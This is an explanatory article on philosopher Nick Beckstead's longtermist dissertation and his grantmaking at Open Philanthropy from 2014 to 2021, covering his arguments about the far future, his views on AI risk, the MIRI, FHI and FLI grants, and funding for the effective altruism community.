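# Nick Beckstead at Open Philanthropy: AI and long-term grantmaking, 2014 to 2021

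## The funder, the philosopher and his argument about the far future

Nick Beckstead is an American philosopher who made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, from the end of 2014 to November 2021. His doctoral dissertation, on how much the distant future matters, became one of the founding texts of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. At Open Philanthropy he investigated grants on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and grants to expand the community working on catastrophic risks. He left to run the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

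### How Open Philanthropy makes grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and most of the money Open Philanthropy directs comes from the couple's fortune. It funds a wide range of causes. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Beckstead said its largest science bets up to then included a malaria project, a maker of meat substitutes and a neuroscience laboratory.

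A grant begins with a member of staff, the grant investigator, who looks into a possible recipient, including its plans and budget, and makes the case for the grant to colleagues. If those with the authority to approve it agree, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant and a donor, usually Good Ventures, pays. This is why Open Philanthropy's public pages describe grants as "recommended". The pages give the sum, the purpose and some of the reasoning. Many also name the investigator and add that this person reviewed the text but did not write it.

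The investigator is therefore the person who examined a grant and argued for it, but may not have had the idea, settled the amount or given the final approval. When a grant page lists Beckstead as the investigator, that is good evidence that he thought the grant worth making, weaker evidence that he would have explained the reasons in the page's words, and no evidence that he decided alone.

### From Rutgers to Open Philanthropy

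Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy before taking a PhD at Rutgers University in New Jersey under the moral philosopher Larry Temkin. While studying, he joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* lists Beckstead's posts up to 2013: director of research at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities; summer research analyst at GiveWell; trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism; and, newly, research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

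Beckstead spent almost two years at the institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival under the direction of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He and his colleague Toby Ord contributed a piece on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) to the 2014 report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser. At the end of 2014 he moved to Open Philanthropy, where his early writing covered subjects well outside philosophy, such as animal product alternatives and the mechanisms of ageing.

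### The argument of the dissertation

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead argues that, from a global perspective, the most important thing we can do is whatever has the best expected effect on "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over a period that may last trillions of years. He calls this the Main Thesis. The expected effect is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and "descendants" includes any valuable successors, human or not. The thesis is only about how good or bad the consequences are and doesn't specify how much anyone must sacrifice to improve them.

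The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity might last for millions of years, or billions, or even trillions.
2. If it might last that long, the expected value of its future is astronomically large.
3. Some things humanity could do would shift the expected course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and we can shift its course by that much, then doing what is best for its course matters more than anything else.

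Beckstead sets the bar in the third premise low: making the future one millionth better, in expectation, would clear it.

He gets from the length of the future to its value by dividing history into long periods, such as centuries, scoring each one and adding the scores. This method requires four assumptions. Additionality means that a period with people living good lives is better than an empty one. Period Independence means that the amount of value a good period adds does not depend on how other periods go. Temporal Impartiality means that a period's value does not depend on when it occurs, and Risk Neutrality means that the value of a gamble equals its expected value. Each of the main objections is to at least one of these assumptions or to the third premise.

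The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether future people count. If a billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, the total would come to 10^16 lives. A project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10, or 10 billion, expected lives, compared with 8,000 if only the 8 billion people now alive counted. A health programme that was certain to save a million people would be worth far more than the project if only present people counted, but 10,000 times less if future people counted too.

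Beckstead does his own calculation in years. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. This gives an expected duration of at least 10 billion years, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. He compares this with a dramatic worldwide success that makes the present century go twice as well, which he counts as one extra century, and concludes that the cut in risk is at least 100 times better.

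Nearly all of that figure comes from the longest future. The 1% chance of a billion years alone contributes only 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million cut would then add ten years, a tenth of what doubling the value of this century would achieve. The comparison therefore depends on a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, for which no data exist. Beckstead acknowledges that his case is speculative and writes that he lacks great confidence in the thesis. He wants readers to conclude only that it could well be true and deserves more thought than it gets.

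### Ripple effects, and the passage on rich and poor countries

The third premise needs an account of how people alive now could affect the far future. If a surgeon cures a child's blindness, the child's better life is a proximate benefit, the fairly short-run and predictable kind people usually have in mind when they do good. The cure also has ripple effects, as the child grows up to produce more, the parents gain time, and the people they deal with benefit in turn. Such effects may speed up development, which in Beckstead's terms means the world moves faster along the path it was already on. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb is an example, since someone else would have invented it later if he had not.

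A trajectory change alters the course of the world's development. Beckstead's examples include the rise of Christianity and the US Constitution, which its framers could easily have written differently and later generations have found hard to amend. Human extinction would be the extreme case. Bostrom had concluded from similar premises that altruists should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead thinks this does not follow, because a lasting improvement in values or institutions might make the whole future slightly better and might be much easier to achieve.

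He therefore leaves open whether the best work is targeted at a specific danger, such as an asteroid, or broad, such as improving education. Ordinary progress might matter a great deal because of its effect on risk. In a rough calculation, he supposes a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If moving through the century one year faster made the war 1% less likely, the gain would be 10^-8 of the future, or 100 expected years. He adds that someone else might calculate a loss instead of a gain. By 2017 he had grown less sceptical of targeted work, and AI was a main reason to pursue it.

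His most disputed sentence comes from this discussion of ripple effects. He first says that he now ranks reducing suffering on factory farms lower than before, because he thinks it does little to shape the far future. He then turns to saving lives. Richer countries, he writes, have more innovation and more productive workers, so a life saved there may have larger ripple effects. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he considers saving a life about equally important in rich and poor countries. But it now seems "more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", "other things being equal". He discusses the example again later in the dissertation, more tentatively.

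Critics of longtermism, including the philosopher Émile Torres, have quoted the sentence as a sign of where the view leads. They say it ranks the rich above the poor and could justify taking help away from the people who need it most. Defenders answer that the claim is about side effects, not the worth of the people saved, and that other things are far from equal. Charities can save a life in the poorest countries for a few thousand dollars, a small fraction of what it costs in a rich one. Beckstead had worked for two organisations that steered donors towards such charities.

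The defence reads the sentence correctly, and on that reading no policy follows directly from it. But the defence does not fully answer the worry. If ripple effects are far larger than immediate benefits, as Beckstead thinks they might be, a large enough difference in ripple effects between countries could outweigh the difference in cost. He never estimates the difference in ripple effects, and elsewhere in the same chapter he writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how positive they are.

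### Do future people count, and can we help them?

Many people feel that nobody suffers by never existing. Philosophers call theories based on this intuition person-affecting views. These views distinguish people who will exist anyway from "extra" people, whose existence depends on our choice, and give the extra people less weight or none. If extra people have no weight, losing a future of 10^16 lives doesn't count as a loss, and the project in the example is worth only its 8,000 lives.

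Beckstead described the intuition to Wiblin as a show of hands. If you ask everyone who has lost out because a future utopia never came about to raise a hand, no one will. He replied that no one could raise a hand as a beneficiary of preventing a future hell either, yet hardly anybody would think preventing it was worthless.

A defender can respond with an asymmetry: miserable extra lives make an outcome worse, while happy ones make it no better. This fits most people's view that it is wrong to conceive a child whose life will be nothing but pain, but not wrong to forgo a happy one. Beckstead attacks the asymmetry by imagining a mother who can have either a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life will certainly be neutral. The asymmetric view favours the neutral life, because the first option could make the outcome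 worse but never better. The same reasoning implies that, leaving aside the interests of people now alive, preventing extinction would be bad, since some future people will suffer and the happiness of all the others adds nothing.

Milder person-affecting views, which give extra people less weight, avoid these results but barely weaken the argument. If each future life counts for a hundredth as much as a present one, the project in the example still gains the equivalent of 100 million lives.

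Beckstead admits that his position has an implausible implication that is hard for views like his to avoid. A philanthropist can restore the sight of ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten children who would not otherwise exist. If happy extra lives count in full, paying the couples seems to do more good, because each child gets sight along with everything else in a good life. Beckstead compares theories over a wide range of cases, because he thinks moral intuitions are too unreliable and inconsistent for a few counterexamples to refute a theory. He judges that person-affecting views do worse overall, above all in cases of extinction. A reader who trusts the intuition about the ten blind people more than any intuition about the end of the world could use the same method and reach a different conclusion.

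Beckstead also argues against the view that future people count but good centuries matter less once there have been enough of them. In his example, world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations, then learn that a vast and happy civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth long ago. If good periods had diminishing value, this discovery would make the defence less important, which seems absurd.

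Time discounting, which some economists favour, gives the future even less weight. At 5% a year, a child who cuts a foot on buried glass in 10 years counts for more than 100 times as much as a child who suffers the same injury in 110 years. Beckstead accepts discounting money, which can be invested and grow, but he objects to treating the injury itself as less bad because it happens later. Few moral philosophers disagree. Some economists reply that without a discount rate we would owe the future nearly everything we have. He answers that this is a reason to limit how much morality can demand, not to misjudge how bad an injury is.

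The objection from unpredictability is the empirical claim that, although the future may be immense, we cannot foresee how our actions will affect it. Beckstead told Wiblin that anyone who says this must believe that nothing we do could lower the risk of nuclear war, an asteroid strike, a pandemic or an AI disaster. He finds that hard to believe when thousands of able people could be developing vaccines faster or detecting outbreaks sooner. In his dissertation, he points to steps already taken, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and tracking large asteroids.

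These examples make it likely that humanity as a whole can reduce some risks, but they do not show by how much, and a single grant would account for only a very small part of any reduction. Beckstead also accepts that improving the institutions of powerful countries might do more for the long run than work on particular risks. He treats that as a reasonable disagreement about degree.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

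Beckstead himself develops the objection that troubles him most, in chapters 6 and 7 of the dissertation and again ten years later with the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with you on your deathbed, where God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and you die that night.

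There are three possible responses. On a timid theory, some swap is a mistake, because at some point a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. On a reckless theory, every swap is an improvement, so a minute chance of something vast is better than any sure thing. The third response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. These are the only responses because, if every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, a last ticket with any chance of winning, however small, must be better than a first ticket that is certain to win.

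Timidity usually comes from an upper limit on how good things can get. With such a limit, the worth of what we do here depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because things once went well in distant galaxies. Ignoring very small probabilities is no better, since we can describe almost any outcome in enough detail to make it very improbable.

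Recklessness leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Anyone who prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite prize to a sure thing should like the same chance of an infinite prize at least as much. Any chance of infinite value, however small, then beats every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value, even though they are almost sure it is impossible.

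Even someone who thinks timidity is probably correct may end up with reckless preferences if they handle doubt about moral theories as they would doubt about facts, by weighting each theory's utility function by their credence in it and adding up the results. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the total, so even the slightest credence in a reckless theory is enough. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as a reason to handle moral doubt in some other way.

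The paradox applies directly to the argument about the far future, because Period Independence sets no limit on how many good periods can add up and is reckless when combined with Risk Neutrality. Beckstead's figure of 10,000 expected years has the same form as one of the devil's tickets. A one-in-a-million change in risk, multiplied by a one-in-10,000 chance of the longest future, gives a one-in-10-billion chance of 100 trillion years.

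Beckstead offers a practical workaround rather than a solution. He proposes using his four assumptions to compare finite outcomes, and presuming that whatever helps our descendants survive and flourish also gives them the best chance of achieving infinite value, if that is possible at all. Where the presumption fails, he would switch to a timid theory. He concedes that the combination is inconsistent, and compares it to physicists' use of both quantum mechanics and general relativity, although the two theories conflict. The comparison is limited because physicists can check by experiment where each theory holds, and nobody has a comparable check on where expected value stops being a safe guide.

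### Later versions of the thesis

Beckstead, by then a full-time grantmaker, restated the thesis in a short chapter in 2019. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers at Oxford, then gave it the form that most academic debate now addresses. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they aim to make the argument more rigorous and to show that it holds under a much wider range of moral and empirical views. They also make a claim about what we ought to do, a question Beckstead had set aside. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, trace the thesis back to Beckstead's wording but contend that the standard argument supports only a rather minimal version of it, which covers a small set of risks and choices.

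## The first AI grants, 2016 to 2018

In 2017 Beckstead told Wiblin that he had come to favour targeted work, such as preparing for the risks of AI, over broad work, partly because targeted work was more neglected. Many people want faster economic growth for reasons of their own, but very few were working on the risks of advanced AI. *Broad vs narrow interventions* cites a later estimate by Toby Ord that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

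Beckstead's other reason was that the case for worrying about AI had held up. He told Wiblin that for a while he was waiting for a "secret argument", known to better-informed people, that AI mattered less than it seemed. After years of following the debate, he largely hadn't heard one.

How much this proves depends on who was looking for the flaw. People who find a worry silly seldom spend years refuting it, and Beckstead had worked under Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book about the danger. Open Philanthropy had some evidence from outside that circle. Early in 2015, two people attended a conference in Puerto Rico on its behalf, held by the Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach group. An open letter that followed convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin. Even so, it ranked biosecurity above AI that year.

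Beckstead described two dangers to Wiblin. In the first, people lose control of a powerful AI system because its goals differ from what its designers intended. Preventing this is the problem of AI alignment. In the second, the system does what its users want, but a small group of users gains great power and uses it badly. The dangers can worsen each other, since rivals who fear what the others would do with such power are less willing to wait until alignment is solved. He thought effective altruists had concentrated on the technical problem and neglected the political problem of finding a plan that the main companies and states could accept. The political problem was also among the areas where Open Philanthropy had the most trouble finding people to fund.

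The second danger could change the whole future without killing anyone. In an online comment, Beckstead recommended thinking of AI as a source of long-term technological and cultural lock-in rather than as a global catastrophic risk (one that could derail civilisation worldwide). In his dissertation's terms, AI could cause a trajectory change.

### Yearly risks and step risks

Beckstead doubted that the dangers of advanced AI meant it should arrive later, and explained why to Wiblin by separating two kinds of risk. Some risks build up over time. Each year that countries hold large nuclear arsenals, for example, brings another chance of war. Other risks come with a particular advance, such as the first very powerful AI system, and civilisation faces them once, whenever it makes that advance. Faster progress means fewer years of exposure to the first kind of risk but may leave less time to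 prepare for the second.

This example shows how the two risks trade off, using illustrative numbers that are not Beckstead's. Suppose civilisation needs 100 years to reach a safe state, faces a 0.1% risk of destruction in each of those years, and must also take one step that carries a 10% risk. Its chance of survival is 0.999^100 × 0.9, or about 81.4%. If it gets there in 50 years and the step is no more dangerous, its chance of survival rises to about 85.6%. But if going faster raises the step's risk above about 14.4%, the slower route is safer.

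Beckstead had already tried a calculation of this kind for AI in *Differential Technological Development* (2015). He took his figures from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would end those other risks. Getting AI a year sooner would then remove about 0.16 points of risk, and a relative increase of about 3.3% in the risk from AI itself would cancel that benefit.

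He did not try to model whether it would rise by that much, which was the hard part. He did give an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year lost would then raise the risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.16-point benefit. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. He had little confidence in the survey figures and noted that the model ignored which country or company got advanced AI first. He concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress on the risk of extinction "seems unclear".

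Two years later he leaned a little further towards speed. He guessed that faster growth was good on balance, because prosperous societies tend to be more peaceful and readier to compromise, and because powerful AI, if it went well, could remove many other dangers. He was less sure about AI that might arrive within a couple of decades, when the world would be less prepared. He didn't mainly expect it that soon, but he thought it likely enough to matter. He told Wiblin that where civilisation ends up is far more important than how soon it gets there, so speed matters mostly through its effect on risk.

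Safety research can lower the step risk whatever the pace of progress. In the example, cutting the step risk from 10% to 9% would raise survival from 81.4% to 82.3% on the same timetable. Open Philanthropy could therefore fund such work without settling whether progress should go faster, provided the research did not speed up AI too much.

### The 2016 grant to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It was among the first groups to write at length about what people now call AI alignment. In its main research programme, agent foundations, MIRI looked for mathematical accounts of good reasoning, hoping this would one day let people build advanced AI whose reasoning they understood. Few academics worked on anything similar, so potential donors found the results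 very hard to judge.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000. Beckstead was the primary investigator, although his title was Program Officer for Scientific Research. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, did much of the work of assessing the research. Open Philanthropy explained the decision at unusual length on the grant page and stated that "we" meant mainly Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. The page is therefore better evidence of Beckstead's views than most grant pages, though it also reflects the views of others.

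MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers judging the submission. Four results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. The fifth, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

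Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The remaining result, on a method called logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research programme was supposed to make AI safer. Beckstead talked to MIRI's staff about management, hiring and budget. The three Open Philanthropy staff and the advisers then spent a day discussing what they had learned.

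The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the paper on reflection, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done it. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers considered the total output comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They expected a supervised student to do substantially more. Most of them doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

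### MIRI's forecast and reply

Before the papers went out, Beckstead had emailed Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to ask what the reviewers would say and how much their answers should count. He invited Soares to tell him if the exercise was a waste of time and to propose a better one. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the exchange, including his forecasts for the outside reviewers:

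| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% |

The reviews broadly matched his expectations, except that the reflection paper did better. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, since they lacked the time for the long conversations the work required. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from lukewarm reviews. But weak research would have led to the same warning and the same reviews, so the warning was not evidence that the work was good. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling way to measure progress other than the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

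Soares accepted many of the criticisms. One reviewer found gaps in the proofs of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and a MIRI researcher posted clarifications. Soares also agreed that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone. The methods in *Inductive Coherence* respect logical relations, so the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. Those in *Asymptotic Convergence* learn from patterns. After seeing many digits of pi, for example, they should give a distant digit the same probability of being 3 as of being 5. The simplest ways of achieving these two properties had seemed incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) therefore remained more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

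He attributed most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to two deeper disagreements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research was more likely to change which kind of advanced AI came first. Reviews of individual papers could not settle either disagreement.

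### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top amount, probably for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop prioritizing fundraising. Open Philanthropy decided against it because it had doubts about MIRI's research. MIRI spent about $2 million a year at the time, so a $500,000 grant was roughly a quarter of its annual budget. It also had more than a year's spending in reserve.

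Many of the reasons for giving MIRI some money were unrelated to the five results. Open Philanthropy admitted that its assessment might be wrong, and if it was, few conventional funders would support MIRI instead. MIRI was likely to bring more people into a neglected field, and its unusual pessimism about safety measures might help it find problems that others missed. It had started a second research programme, closer to current machine learning, which might turn out better. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having drawn attention to alignment so early. The grant was also partly payment for the time MIRI's senior staff had given to the review.

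However, MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or afraid to be associated with it, and a larger MIRI might do more of this damage.

Open Philanthropy settled on the sum it thought would best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but would not meet all of MIRI's needs. The amount was close to what it expected to offer strong academic grantees, though it did not rate MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs. It expected to renew the grant after one year, but after two years it would want a stronger case for the research or some other new achievement.

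### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

The increase came sooner than planned. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raise at least as much from other sources.

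Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom it did not name. The researcher cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field and had the trust of at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. The second reason was that it had by then made several other AI grants, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

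On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it thought that work so different from other research on AI safety had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. Although one enthusiastic review would be poor grounds for concluding that the research was probably valuable, a review from someone well qualified is useful evidence for this weaker claim, because the earlier failure to find such an enthusiast had been a reason to think the chance might be negligible. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a comparable grant on such a review alone.

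Still, the more experts a funder consults, the more likely it is that one of them will be enthusiastic, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many it had tried. It presented the review mainly as an answer to its difficulty judging technical quality. In 2016 it had also doubted whether agent foundations would reduce the danger even if the mathematics was excellent, and it did not say that the review had removed this doubt. The review was a good reason to keep funding MIRI, but a weak reason to raise the amount so steeply. The second reason better explains the increase, since Open Philanthropy had chosen the original $500,000 partly for the signal it would send.

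Open Philanthropy did not name an investigator in its account of the renewal. Beckstead had led the first grant and may have led this one too, but that is a guess. A committee set MIRI's later grants, including Open Philanthropy's 2019 award.

MIRI has since moved towards policy and public communication. Its listed publications from 2024 and 2025 include papers on AI governance and on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a representative wrote that MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, and cited its recent book as evidence that it could change course.

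### The Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

Beckstead also investigated two small general support grants to the Future of Life Institute, which it could spend on any of its work. The first, in May 2017, was for $100,000, and Open Philanthropy expected it to go mainly towards running a call for proposals for technical research on AI risk. The second, in 2018, was a renewal of $250,000 over two years.

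Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning for either grant. It had explained more about its 2016 grant of $100,000 to the institute, for which it named no investigator. It was impressed by the Puerto Rico conference, but doubted that a planned campaign for universities and cities to divest from nuclear weapons would change policy, or that the institute's news service would improve press coverage. There is no evidence of whether Beckstead shared those doubts.

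His largest AI-related grant in these years went to his former employer, the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a set of awards from July 2018 worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. They funded work on AI, biosecurity and what the institute called macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts paid for a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

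The grant database lists $12,250,810, which is the part of the package Open Philanthropy had committed by its last update, in January 2021, converted into dollars. The rest depended on successful hiring. At mid-2018 exchange rates, the full sum in pounds would have been worth between $17 million and $18 million.

Beckstead's time at the institute helped him judge its people and also gave him reason to think well of them. He had taken part in an earlier decision that affected some of them, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that he was still a research associate at their institute and had social ties with many of the staff. The page on the 2018 awards has no such disclosure and does not list who else assessed the awards. The institute closed in April 2024.

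### Grants that colleagues led

In 2015, Open Philanthropy contributed to the first formal call for research proposals on AI safety. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute planned to distribute about $6 million of it in this round. Howie Lempel, then the program officer for global catastrophic risks, reviewed the first applications with Amodei's help and found more good ones than the money would cover. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the call funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. Beckstead, then a research analyst, took part in the decisions, but GiveWell credits Lempel with the review.

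The same disclosures show how small the field was. Dewey, a friend and former colleague of Beckstead's, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and was helping to run the call for proposals. A year later he helped Beckstead assess MIRI. Two of the proposals were on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee, and two were on behalf of MIRI, whose former director, Muehlhauser, had joined GiveWell.

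After Dewey joined Open Philanthropy, he led some of the AI grants. He investigated a two-year, $100,000 grant to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Claire Zabel, who worked with Beckstead on other grants, investigated a $150,000 grant for a MIRI programme that helped programmers move into AI safety, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Beckstead told Wiblin in 2017 that he divided most of his week between biology grants and support for effective altruism, including its work on existential risk, so AI was not his main job at the time.

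Two of Open Philanthropy's best-known early AI grants were about $5.5 million in 2016 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. It is not established who investigated either grant, so there is no good basis for crediting them to Beckstead.

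## Funding the effective altruism community, 2016 to 2021

Open Philanthropy can fund work on catastrophic risks only if there are people able to do it. It now calls grants meant to increase the number and skill of these people "capacity building". When Beckstead began making such grants, Open Philanthropy described their goal as growing and empowering the effective altruism community.

According to the theory, a book, talk or conference introduces people to effective altruism. Some of them start giving away part of their income, and a smaller number change careers. A few end up working full time on AI, biosecurity or another catastrophic risk, and may later start their own organisations. Open Philanthropy describes the people it hopes to find as future "partners, critics, and grantees".

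On this theory, a few hundred committed specialists could matter more than tens of thousands of sympathisers. Beckstead (2017) discussed the grants in *EA Community Building*, along with what work the movement needed more and less of. He thought that year that the movement should make good use of the people it already had before seeking mass membership.

The Centre for Effective Altruism was moving in the same direction. In *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), its staff wrote that the movement particularly needed very engaged people who could do full-time research or policy work. They thought a small number of people might produce much of the movement's value. They also thought that relying on local groups and conferences might miss some of those who could contribute most, because people tend to mix with others like themselves.

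The last steps of the theory are very hard to observe. Nobody can tell, for example, whether a conference in 2017 made a disaster in 2040 less likely. Beckstead and the organisations he funded therefore looked at earlier signs, mainly promises to donate and changes in career plans.

### The 2017 grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million in general support for the Centre, with Beckstead as the investigator. The Centre ran the movement's main conferences, supported local groups and included Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give 10% of their income over their careers.

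According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, these pledges added up to about $1.4 billion. Open Philanthropy expected members to pay only a fraction of that, and some would have given anyway. Its relatively low estimate was that the pledges would bring effective charities at least $150 million that they would not otherwise have received. The Centre had spent less than $5 million in its history, so by that estimate each dollar spent would lead to $30 or more in donations. The Centre had already influenced nearly $23 million in donations, or about $5 per dollar spent, so most of the estimated benefit depended on members keeping their pledges for decades.

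Pledges are also an imprecise measure of progress on catastrophic risks, because members choose where their money goes. Giving What We Can reported that its members had recorded more than $1.3 million in gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2015. Those gifts don't add anyone to the AI or biosecurity workforce. The Centre's record of attracting talented people was closer to the purpose of the grant, but Open Philanthropy did not quantify it.

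Beckstead believed that a large majority of the money and talent had gone to much more valuable projects than it would have otherwise. He relied on surveys of people who had taken the pledge, conversations with people who had joined the movement, and an assumption that when reasonable arguments change the minds of thoughtful, well-meaning people, the result is probably good. Only people who already find the movement's arguments reasonable will accept that assumption. The surveys and conversations are better evidence, although they depend on what members believed they would have done if they had never joined.

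A large grant can also lead other donors to give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy worried less about this than usual because it expected the Centre for Effective Altruism's other donors to share its aims. In *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the Centre predicted that some of its largest donors would cut back, leaving it with an extra $1.5 million that year instead of $2.5 million. It planned to pass on about half of Open Philanthropy's money, to local groups or through a new programme called EA Grants. The first round of EA Grants drew over 700 applicants and gave £370,000 to 21 projects.

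Open Philanthropy had reservations about the Centre's management, marketing and research. Some of its staff had found the 2015 and 2016 conferences poorly organised and too concerned with prestige. The Centre replied that one person had been managing three conferences and that it would hire another person. It had already cut back its marketing after complaints, but applications to the next conferences fell sharply, and it now thought it had cut back too far. It had also closed several research projects.

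Open Philanthropy planned to renew the grant a year later for $1.25 million to $2.5 million, while providing less than half of the Centre's budget. In June 2018 it recommended £2 million ($2,688,000), slightly above that range. Beckstead was again the investigator. The original grant page had listed more than a dozen questions for follow-up, such as how many people the Centre had helped to join the movement. By the renewal, Open Philanthropy had decided to report most such findings internally and publish only unusually clear or important lessons, so outsiders could not see how the Centre had done on most of these questions.

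### Scoring the membership forecast

Outsiders can check one forecast Beckstead made, about the number of Giving What We Can members on 1 January 2018. He gave a 7% chance of fewer than 3,500 members, 71% of 3,500 to 5,000, 17% of 5,000 to 7,500, and 5% of more than 7,500.

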